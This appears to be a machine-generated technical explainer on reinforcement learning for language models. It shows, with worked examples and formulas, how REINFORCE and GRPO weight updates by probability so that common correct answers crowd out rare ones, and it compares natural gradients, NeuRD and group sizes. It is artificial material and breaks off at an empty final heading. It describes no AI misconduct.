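# Why on-policy policy gradients favour frequent responses over rare successes

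## How a policy gradient trains a model on its own samples

A policy gradient method trains a model by trial and error. The model samples outputs from its current probabilities, a scoring rule gives each output a reward, and a small change to the model's parameters makes outputs with high rewards more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of worked examples. AI developers use it to train large language models on mathematics, programming and formal proof, where a program can check whether an output is correct.

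A standard policy gradient trains a model only on outputs that the model samples. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers sum to n². The model writes a correct proof by induction with probability 0.24. With probability 0.01 it writes another correct proof, which expresses each odd number 2k − 1 as k² − (k − 1)² so that the sum telescopes. It fails with probability 0.75. A proof checker gives both correct proofs a reward of 1, but training can reinforce a proof only when the model samples it, and the model samples the induction proof 24 times as often on average.

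The probabilities in this example are invented, but the situation occurs in practice. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language with an automatic checker. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already common, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs.

### Policies, logits and expected return

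A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A complete output is called a response, y, or a trajectory in the general reinforcement learning literature. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy, π, is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

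The mathematics is easier if each whole response has a single logit of its own, $z_y$. Then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses the same simplification, with one logit per final outcome, to separate the effect of the training objective from everything else that happens in a network. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to every logit leaves them unchanged. In the example, induction is 24 times as probable as telescoping, so its logit is higher by ln 24, about 3.18.

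Standard policy gradients increase the expected return, the average reward of responses drawn from the policy:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, J is the total probability of all correct responses, or the success rate p. Here p = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. A policy that wrote the induction proof with probability 0.25 and never telescoped would have the same expected return, because J has no term for preserving the telescoping proof.

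### The REINFORCE estimator

Increasing J by gradient ascent requires $\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)$, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. One line of calculus gets around the problem. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, and therefore

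$$\nabla \pi(y) = \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y).$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, and sampling can estimate an average. Draw N responses, score them, and compute

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

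This is the REINFORCE estimator. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for neural networks with random units and proved that, with a single learning rate for all weights, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, so any program that returns a number can supply it. The factor π(y) no longer appears in the formula, but sampling still applies it, because a response with probability 0.01 is drawn on average once in a hundred samples.

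The vector $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, known as the score, points in the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score is the sum of the token scores. A single reward at the end multiplies every token score. In reinforcement learning more generally, the probability of a trajectory also includes terms for the environment, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that these drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters.

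With one logit per response, the score takes a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(y)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1-\pi(y) & \text{if } j = y,\\ -\pi(j) & \text{if } j\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Each rewarded draw thus raises the logit of the sampled response and lowers the logits of all the others, each in proportion to its own probability. In the example, one draw of the induction proof raises its logit by 0.76 (times the learning rate) and lowers telescoping's by 0.01. One draw of the telescoping proof raises its logit by 0.99 and lowers induction's by 0.24. The rare proof's logit therefore rises more per draw, but the induction proof is drawn 24 times as often.

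### Baselines and advantages

Plain REINFORCE is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed responses contribute nothing to the gradient, and the update raises the probability of every correct response, whether the prompt was easy or hard. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, which gives the advantage, A = r − b.

Subtracting a constant from every reward might seem to change what the model learns. On average it does not, because probabilities always sum to 1:

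$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big] = b\sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The argument holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled response, which is the condition Williams imposed. The natural choice is the average reward for the prompt, which is 0.25 in the example. Each correct proof then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. Sampling a failed attempt now lowers its probability, but the expected update is unchanged.

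Williams had no theory of which baseline works best. Later work found the one that minimises variance, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes as the average reward weighted by how strongly each response changes the model. This is about the same as the plain average if successes and failures change the model about equally. In language models they often don't, because failed responses tend to be longer. The plain average then leaves more noise than necessary, but it doesn't change the expected update.

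### Where the samples and rewards come from

Training is on-policy when the current policy π produces the responses, as the derivation above assumes. It is off-policy when they come from another distribution μ, such as an older copy of the model. The estimator then needs to weight each response by π(y)/μ(y), the importance weight, which is larger for responses that π produces more often than μ does. This weighting restores the right average as long as μ can produce every response that π can.

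In practice, the same training loop can include both on-policy and off-policy updates. A typical loop freezes a copy of the model, samples a batch from the copy, and then makes one or more updates to the model. At the first update, the copy and the model are identical, so every importance weight is 1 and the method is exactly on-policy. Later updates on the same batch are off-policy because the model has changed since the batch was sampled.

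Fresh samples seem to be worth generating. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version sampled the answers from the starting model, and the other sampled them from the current model as training went on. They performed about equally early on, but the second was clearly better later, once the current model differed more from the starting model.

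Most of the work discussed here uses verifiable rewards. Earlier training of language models relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and no reward otherwise, and named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verification function is much harder to exploit than a reward model, and it gives every correct response the same reward, however common or rare the response is.

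### GRPO and a group of eight

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, now the usual reference point for this kind of training. A practitioners' guide from November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), still recommends plain GRPO as the place to start. For each prompt the method samples a group of N responses and sets the advantage of response i to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

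The group's mean reward is the baseline, so training doesn't require a separate network to predict rewards. Every token in a response has the same advantage. The full objective also limits how far one batch can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

If two of the eight proofs in a group for the odd-numbers prompt are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433.

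| Responses | Reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.857 |
| 6 incorrect | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.286 |

The last column shows REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a related method that compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other seven. RLOO leaves out the response's own reward because including it in the baseline, as GRPO does, breaks Williams's condition. The effect of including it is small. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that subtracting the full group mean gives exactly (N − 1)/N times the leave-one-out advantage. Here 0.75 is seven-eighths of 0.857. This constant factor only changes the effective learning rate.

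The values in the table don't depend on which correct proofs the group contains. If one used induction and the other telescoping, both would have an advantage of 1.73. But each correct proof has a 0.96 probability of using induction, so in a group with two correct proofs, there is about a 92% chance that both use induction and telescoping gets no reinforcement. If all eight responses had failed, or all had succeeded, every advantage would be zero.

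### Pass@k

The success rate describes what happens when the model gets one attempt. Where a checker is available, users can also sample many responses and keep one that passes. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt with success rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 equals p, so for 0/1 rewards it is the same as the expected return. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, a single sample passed with probability 0.005. By the formula, a hundred samples would solve it about 39% of the time.

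Putting a measured success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and use

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the chance that k samples picked from the n without replacement include a correct one.

When k is large, average pass@k over many prompts depends heavily on the prompts with a small but nonzero success rate, so it is a common test of whether a model has lost its rare successes during training. The test is incomplete because pass@k for any one prompt depends only on the success rate p. If the model stopped producing the telescoping proof and the probability of the induction proof rose to 0.25, pass@k on that prompt would not change for any k.

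### Two meanings of "bias"

An estimator is biased if its average differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. REINFORCE and RLOO are unbiased estimators of the gradient of expected return, but GRPO's two divisions introduce bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, which favours short correct answers and reduces the penalty on long wrong ones. The 2025 paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

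Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find another statistical bias. The group mean is an unbiased estimate of p over all groups, but a biased one over only the groups that contain both successes and failures. For p = 0.25 and groups of eight, it averages about 0.278 in these mixed groups, so correct answers there get slightly less credit than they should.

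"Sampling bias" here means that the update is divided unevenly among responses that earned the same reward, with frequent responses favoured over rare ones. An estimator with no statistical bias can still have a large sampling bias, because the gradient it correctly estimates may itself be uneven. Drawing more samples brings the estimate closer to that gradient but does not make the gradient more even. Small groups worsen the problem, since most of them do not contain the rare response.

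Researchers disagree about what causes the unevenness. He et al., who call it "rank bias", think the GRPO loss does not inherently favour probable solutions and suspect that the optimiser causes the bias. Sinha et al. attribute it to the expected return itself, which weights each outcome's reward by its probability.

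## Why the expected update is weighted by probability

The disagreement between He et al. and Sinha and colleagues is easier to judge in a model with only three possible responses, where the exact gradient takes a few lines of arithmetic. The exact gradient has no sampling noise, so any remaining unevenness must come from the objective or the update rule.

### The gradient of a softmax policy

The baseline does not change the expected update, so the gradient of the expected return can use advantages in place of rewards:

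$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Number the responses, and let response i have probability $p_i$, logit $z_i$ and advantage $A_i = r_i - J$. Write $\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ for 1 when k = i and 0 otherwise. After a draw of response k, the score's entry for logit i is $\mathbf{1}[k=i]-p_i$, so the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k p_k A_k\big(\mathbf{1}[k=i]-p_i\big) = p_iA_i - p_i\sum_k p_kA_k = p_iA_i.$$

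The last sum is zero because the average advantage under the policy is zero. So, under gradient ascent with small steps, each logit changes at a rate equal to the probability of its response times that response's advantage.

The factor $p_i$ comes from the softmax. Raising a logit by a small amount δ raises its response's probability by $p_i(1-p_i)\delta$, which is 0.16δ for a response with probability 0.20 but only about 0.02δ for one with probability 0.02. Gradient ascent changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the expected return. Raising a rare response's logit increases the expected return only slightly, so the logit's update is small.

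*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the same formula for problems with many successive decisions and warns that a small gradient does not show that a policy is good, because a large advantage can be multiplied by a tiny probability. For example, the logit of a response with an advantage of 0.78 and a probability of one in a million changes at a rate of only 0.00000078.

### Two correct responses, one ten times as common

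Suppose that correct responses A and B have probabilities 0.20 and 0.02, and that a single wrong response has the remaining 0.78. The expected return is 0.22, so both correct responses have an advantage of 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.22. The logit rates are

- A: 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156
- B: 0.02 × 0.78 = 0.0156
- wrong: 0.78 × (−0.22) = −0.1716

A and B earn the same reward, but A's logit rises ten times as fast.

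A rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability, because the softmax compares each logit with all the others. Writing a dot for the rate of change, the relative growth of a probability is

$$\frac{\dot p_i}{p_i} = \dot z_i - \sum_k p_k\dot z_k.$$

The second term is the average logit rate, weighted by probability. Here it is 0.20 × 0.156 + 0.02 × 0.0156 − 0.78 × 0.1716, or about −0.102. Subtracting this negative number raises the relative growth rate of every response, to 0.258 for A and 0.118 for B. Both correct responses gain probability, but A's grows faster.

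Now suppose that A has reached 0.80, B is still at 0.02 and the wrong response has fallen to 0.18. The expected return is 0.82, so both correct responses have an advantage of 0.18 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. B's logit still rises, at a rate of 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036. But A's logit rises at 0.144, and A holds most of the probability, so the average rate weighted by probability is now +0.089. B loses probability because its logit rises more slowly than this average.

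| Start | Response | Probability | Advantage | Logit rate | Relative growth | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.156 | 0.258 | +0.0517 |
| First | B | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.0156 | 0.118 | +0.0024 |
| First | Wrong | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.1716 | −0.069 | −0.0540 |
| Second | A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.055 | +0.0442 |
| Second | B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.0036 | −0.085 | −0.0017 |
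| Second | Wrong | 0.18 | −0.82 | −0.1476 | −0.236 | −0.0425 |

So a correct response can have a positive advantage and a rising logit while its probability falls. If B has probability 0.02 and there is only one wrong response, B's probability starts to fall once A's probability passes about 0.52.

B does better in this example because there is only one wrong response. If the 0.78 of the first start is split among a thousand different wrong responses, each with probability 0.00078, the advantages and the logit rates of A and B stay the same. But each wrong response is now so rare that its logit hardly falls, and the average logit rate becomes +0.031 instead of −0.102. B's relative growth is then 0.0156 − 0.0314, or about −0.016, so B loses probability from the beginning, when A is at only 0.20. Failed attempts at a proof rarely repeat one another word for word, so this version is probably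 closer to what happens in a language model.

In all these cases the success rate rises, because its rate of change is the sum of the squared logit rates, which cannot be negative. Someone tracking only the average reward would see steady improvement while B declined.

The weighting can override a difference in reward. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) follows exact gradients on three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The expected return is 0.149, so the best option's logit rises at 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 and the second-best option's at 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376. The second-best option's logit rises more than four times as fast because that option is five times as probable. In the paper's run, the policy drifted towards a suboptimal option and took over 7,000 iterations to escape.

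### What one draw contributes

The factor $p_i$ is missing from the update that a single sample produces. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) writes the change in the sampled option's logit as the learning rate times $(1-p_i)A_i$. From the first start, a draw of A raises A's logit by 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624, and a draw of B raises B's by 0.98 × 0.78 = 0.764. The imbalance appears only after averaging over draws:

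| Logit | From draws of A | From draws of B | From wrong draws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 × 0.624 = 0.1248 | 0.02 × (−0.156) = −0.0031 | 0.78 × 0.044 = 0.0343 | 0.156 |
| B | 0.20 × (−0.0156) = −0.0031 | 0.02 × 0.764 = 0.0153 | 0.78 × 0.0044 = 0.0034 | 0.0156 |

About 78% of the gap between the totals comes from each response's own draws, because the model draws A ten times as often. The rest comes from draws of wrong responses, each of which raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities.

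Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the missing factor to a cancellation. The gradient to be estimated is $\sum_i A_i\nabla p_i$, a plain sum in which every response counts once. Sampling visits response i with probability $p_i$, so an unbiased estimate must divide by $p_i$. This is an importance correction. But the softmax derivative $\nabla p_i$ contains a factor $p_i$ of its own, and the two cancel:

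$$\frac{1}{p_i}\,A_i\,\nabla p_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\,A_i\,p_i\,\nabla\log p_i = A_i\,\nabla\log p_i.$$

*Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, explains that REINFORCE divides by the action's probability because frequently selected actions would otherwise have an advantage. The division reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A response's own draws would otherwise count roughly in proportion to the square of its probability, and the division makes them count in proportion to the probability itself, which is the weighting in the exact gradient.

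He et al. are therefore right that the loss does not favour probable solutions if they mean one sampled response at a time, but the average over samples does favour them.

### Update rules without the factor

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. The natural policy gradient measures it by how far the policy's probabilities move. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which records how sensitive the probabilities are to each parameter. For a softmax with one logit per response, the entries are $F_{ij} = p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_j)$. Multiplying F by the list of advantages gives

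$$\sum_j F_{ij}A_j = p_iA_i - p_i\sum_j p_jA_j = p_iA_i,$$

which is the ordinary gradient. Undoing F therefore recovers the advantages. (F has no true inverse, because adding a constant to every logit changes nothing, but a pseudo-inverse does the job.) Each logit now moves at the rate $A_i$, and a step of size η changes the probabilities to

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta A_i}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\eta A_k}}.$$

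Two responses with the same reward have the same advantage, so the step multiplies their probabilities by the same number and their ratio stays fixed. From the first start, a step with η = 1 raises A from 0.20 to 0.395 and B from 0.02 to 0.0395. From the second start, it raises B from 0.02 to 0.0226, whereas the ordinary gradient would have lowered it. In Mei and Osband's example, the best option's probability would rise relative to the second-best's from the first step, because its advantage is larger (0.851 against 0.751).

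Under the natural gradient, B stays ten times as rare as A while their rewards are equal, so the method does not by itself make rare responses common. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that every finite step of the exact update leaves the set of possible choices unchanged, so a response with zero probability stays at zero.

Evolutionary game theory arrived at the same dynamics by another route. In the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of a population grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare this with the softmax policy gradient:

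$$\text{replicator: } \dot p_i = p_iA_i, \qquad \text{softmax gradient: } \dot p_i = p_i\Big(p_iA_i - \sum_k p_k^2A_k\Big).$$

In the replicator dynamics, $p_iA_i$ is the rate of change of the probability, while in the softmax gradient it is the rate of change of the logit. Under the replicator dynamics, A still gains ten times as much probability as B. This is just enough to keep their ratio constant, but the softmax gradient applies the probability weight a second time.

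Hennes and colleagues adapted the replicator rule to train neural networks. Their method, NeuRD, changes one line of the standard algorithm so that the gradient skips the softmax. This amounts to using a natural gradient for the softmax and an ordinary gradient for the rest of the network, which avoids inverting a Fisher matrix for millions of parameters.

The NeuRD paper motivates the change with a game of matching pennies that involves no sampling. The learner wins by matching an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest, and it observes the payoff of every option in every round. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely plays tails, so the logit for tails rises slowly even though tails now wins. With a third option that always loses, the learner's regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) grew in proportion to the length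 of the game, while the regret of Hedge, a classical algorithm that matches NeuRD in this setting, stayed constant. Since a correct proof stays correct throughout training, we can infer little about verifiable rewards from the size of this gap. But the experiment does show that rare options recover slowly even when the learner has perfect information about every option.

### Is the objective the cause?

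Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes a structural consequence of maximising expected return, independent of the optimisation algorithm. Their theorem is narrower than that. It assumes a softmax over outcomes and ordinary gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, and its proof goes through $\dot z_i = p_iA_i$. From there it obtains

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j,$$

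so that the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes pulls ahead whenever their advantage is positive. The natural policy gradient increases the same expected return, and under it the right-hand side becomes $A_i - A_j$, or $r_i - r_j$. For equal rewards this is zero. The paper's abstract in fact describes the second law, with the log-ratio evolving linearly in the reward difference, and that law predicts no drift between equals.

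A third rule lowers the ratio instead. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also considers a direct parameterisation, in which the parameters are the probabilities themselves. The derivative of J with respect to $p_i$ is then $r_i$, with no factor of $p_i$. After projection, which keeps the total at 1, A and B gain equal amounts of probability. If each gains 0.01, A goes from 0.20 to 0.21 and B from 0.02 to 0.03, so the ratio drops from 10 to 7. The objective is unchanged, although nobody could train a language model this way because it would need a separate parameter for every possible response.

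| Rule, applied to the same expected return | Relative growth of A | Relative growth of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient on logits | 0.258 | 0.118 | rises |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.78 | 0.78 | stays at 10 |
| Projected gradient on probabilities | 1.67 | 16.7 | falls |

The table uses the first start, and only comparisons within a row mean anything, because each rule has its own scale for step sizes.

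Sinha and colleagues' claim does hold when rewards differ. If one outcome earns 1.0 and another 0.9, only a policy that always produces the better one maximises expected return, so any optimiser that reaches the maximum must eliminate the other. The natural gradient does this too, since each step with η = 1 multiplies the ratio of the better outcome's probability to the other's by $e^{0.1}$, about 1.11. When rewards are 0 or 1, however, every policy that is always correct is equally good. Moving probability from B to another correct response then leaves the expected return unchanged, and the pressure to lose B comes from combining a softmax with an ordinary gradient.

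The theorem also does not imply that entropy bonuses (extra reward for keeping the policy spread out) are ineffective, because adding one changes the objective and therefore its gradient.

This gives some support to He et al.'s suspicion of the optimiser, since changing only how the gradient becomes a step stops the drift. But the optimiser need not be faulty or unusual, because plain gradient ascent already produces the imbalance, and language models do put a softmax over their logits. Sinha and colleagues' diagnosis explains ordinary training more convincingly than their general claim about objectives does.

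### What it costs to remove the factor

The natural gradient treats equal rewards equally, but its exact version needs the advantage of every possible response, and sampling gives information only about the responses drawn. For a sampled update to move each logit by its advantage on average, it has to keep the importance correction that cancels in the ordinary policy gradient. Morrill and colleagues show that the sampled version of NeuRD keeps this correction and has higher variance as a result.

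At the first start, where B has probability 0.02, the corrected update raises B's logit by 0.78/0.02 = 39 when the model draws B and leaves it unchanged otherwise (before multiplying by the learning rate, and ignoring shifts common to all logits). The average change is 0.78, as intended, but the standard deviation is about 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single draw of B would raise its probability from 0.02 to about 0.50, while the ordinary update would raise it to about 0.023.

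Under both rules, the standard deviation of the change in B's logit is about seven times its average, because B appears in only one draw in fifty. The ordinary gradient shrinks both the signal and the noise from a rare response, so B's logit is less noisy than A's. The correction magnifies both, making B's logit about 3.5 times as noisy as A's. Keeping training stable then requires a smaller learning rate or many more samples, which slows learning for the common responses as well.

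Weighting each response by the inverse of its probability is impractical for complete texts. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so its weight would be about 10²³, which no training run could use. Any practical correction has to group responses into kinds, such as proofs by induction, or limit the weights. The inverse probability scaling that Sinha and colleagues propose does both.

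Morrill and colleagues limit the weights by adding a constant to the probability before dividing by it, and they cap the divisor at 1. A constant of 0 gives NeuRD, and a constant of 1 gives almost exactly the ordinary softmax gradient. A constant between the two lowers the variance relative to NeuRD but restores some of the weighting by probability. With a constant of 0.1, the largest jump in B's logit falls from 39 to 0.78/0.12 = 6.5. The average logit rates of A and B become 0.52 and 0.13, a ratio of 4 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for the ordinary gradient and 1 to 1 for the natural one.

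The experiments tested a range of constants on two simple control tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 runs of 300,000 steps at each setting. In the ball task, the full correction was clearly less reliable than the ordinary softmax gradient, and performance came close to that of the ordinary gradient only when the constant reached 1. In the pole task, the constant made little difference, and the corrected method did substantially worse than the ordinary gradient throughout. Every run used the learning rate that worked best for the ordinary gradient, which tilted the comparison in its favour. Neither task rewarded maintaining several solutions, so the experiments could show the correction's drawbacks but had little chance of showing its benefits.

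## What a finite group of samples misses

Exact gradients give the rare correct response B a small push at every update, whereas sampled groups give it a large push from the few groups that contain it and none from the rest. Apart from the bias from GRPO's divisions, the average push is the same, so a small group only adds noise to the exact gradient. The noise still matters because a single training run does not average over all the groups it might have drawn.

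### The chance of drawing nothing

Suppose a class of responses, such as all proofs that telescope, has total probability τ. The N responses in a group are independent, so the chance that none of them belongs to the class is

$$(1-\tau)^N.$$

For τ = 0.01, the probability that a group misses the class entirely is about 0.92 at N = 8, 0.73 at N = 32 and 0.006 at N = 512. A 95% chance of drawing the class at least once requires 299 responses. Developers usually choose the group size by convention, often 8 or 16, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out.

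Training returns to each prompt only a few times. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained language models for ten passes over a set of mathematics problems. With groups of 8, that makes 80 responses per problem. A class of responses that stayed at probability 0.01 throughout would have a 45% chance of never appearing.

### Groups that give no signal

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose responses are all wrong or all correct, because every reward then equals the group mean. This is so even if one of the correct responses is a telescoping proof that the model almost never writes. With success rate μ, the probability of such a unanimous group is

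$$\mu^N + (1-\mu)^N.$$

In a group of 8, the chance that all samples succeed or all fail is under 1% when the success rate μ is 0.5, but 43% when μ = 0.9 and 92% when μ = 0.01. Such a group reinforces no response to that prompt, so it does no direct harm to a rare one. The harm comes from groups that contain both successes and failures but not the rare response.

Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often this happens. Each response falls into one of three regions: the rare correct class (probability τ), the other correct responses (μ − τ) or the wrong ones (1 − μ). The group misses the rare class with probability $(1-\tau)^N$. From this they subtract the two ways in which such a group could be unanimous, all correct or all wrong:

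$$\Pr(\text{signal, but no rare response}) = (1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01:

| Group size N | Misses the rare class | Gives a signal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.916 |
| 32 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.725 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

The risk rises to a peak of 0.917 at N = 7, then falls. Plyusov and colleagues use this shape to explain why some researchers find two responses per prompt enough while others recommend very large groups.

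The figure for N = 2 is low, though, only because half of all pairs produce no update. Pairs cover the rare class worst of all, since 98% of those that give a signal miss it. For the same number of sampled responses, training with pairs also uses four times as many groups as training with groups of eight. Every eight responses then yield about 1.96 updates that miss the rare class, compared with 0.92 for a single group of eight. The formula therefore favours very small groups only if the number of updates is fixed.

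### What happens to an undrawn response

The update to an undrawn response is easy to work out in the model with one logit per response. Let $N_j$ be the number of times that response j appears in the group and $A_j$ its advantage. The score of every draw lowers the logits of the other responses, but these reductions are proportional to the advantages, which sum to zero over the group, so they cancel. The logit of response j changes by $\eta N_jA_j/N$, where η is the learning rate, and the new probabilities are

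$$\pi'(j) = \frac{\pi(j)\,e^{\eta N_jA_j/N}}{Z'}, \qquad Z' = \sum_k \pi(k)\,e^{\eta N_kA_k/N}.$$

An undrawn response keeps its logit, and its probability is divided by Z′. If Z′ exceeds 1, every undrawn response loses the same fraction of its probability, whether it is correct or not.

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from an objective with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. The batch-optimal policy is the one that would be optimal under this objective if the sampled group were all the evidence. It is the expression above with the reference model in place of π and 1/β in place of η, where β is the strength of the penalty. (The formula is exact if the objective multiplies advantages by probabilities. The paper prints log-probabilities, which would change the factors for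 drawn responses but would still scale all undrawn ones equally.) Each training update moves towards this policy but doesn't reach it in one step.

Fan and colleagues also show when undrawn responses lose out. With GRPO's normalised advantages, their bound is

$$Z' \ge 1 + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\big(\bar\pi_+ - \bar\pi_-\big),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\bar\pi_+$ is the average reference probability of the correct draws and $\bar\pi_-$ that of the wrong draws. So undrawn responses lose probability whenever the correct draws were more probable, on average, than the wrong ones.

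In the earlier example, A has probability 0.20, B has 0.02 and wrong responses have 0.78. Suppose a group of eight contains two samples of A, none of B and six wrong responses, and the learning rate is 1. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is 0.75 for each sample of A and −0.25 for each wrong response.

- If there is only one wrong response, its logit falls by 0.1875, Z′ is 0.908 and B rises from 0.020 to 0.022 without being drawn.
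- If a thousand wrong responses share the 0.78 and the group contains six different ones, Z′ is 1.041 and B falls to 0.0192. The success rate meanwhile rises from 0.22 to 0.251.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state that an undrawn correct solution always loses probability through the softmax. The first case is a counterexample, which their proof misses by assuming that Z′ exceeds 1. The second case is probably more typical, since there are usually more ways to fail than to succeed. Plyusov and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly different update rule, showing that the total probability of undrawn correct responses can fall while the success rate rises.

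### Noise picks the winner

Suppose two correct responses start with equal probabilities. Exact gradients would raise their logits at the same rate and keep the probabilities equal, but gradients estimated from sampled groups do not.

Fan and colleagues demonstrate this with a small softmax classifier that chooses among the labels Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They show it only Persian cats for 500 steps, sampling a group of labels at each step and giving a reward of 1 for either correct answer, Cat or Persian. In every variant they tried, the classifier settled on one of these two labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Leave-one-out baselines did not prevent it either. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards, slower when the mean was subtracted, and slower still with GRPO's normalisation. The choice of optimiser also mattered.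 With momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones, the classifier collapsed within 20 steps.

Lochab and colleagues found the same with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started equal, GRPO concentrated on a single one in all five runs: the first in three runs, and each of the other two in one. When one started ahead, even by a modest 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, GRPO concentrated on that one every time.

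*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the noise to genetic drift, the random change in the frequencies of gene variants in a finite population. The typical fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group halves it. Drift alone is as likely to close a gap between responses as to widen it, but in a softmax policy the exact gradient widens the gap once it appears, because the logit of the response that is ahead rises faster. Larger groups therefore only postpone the collapse in the Cat/Persian experiment, because they make the first gap smaller but don't stop the gradient from widening it.

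### A simulation with 128,000 actions

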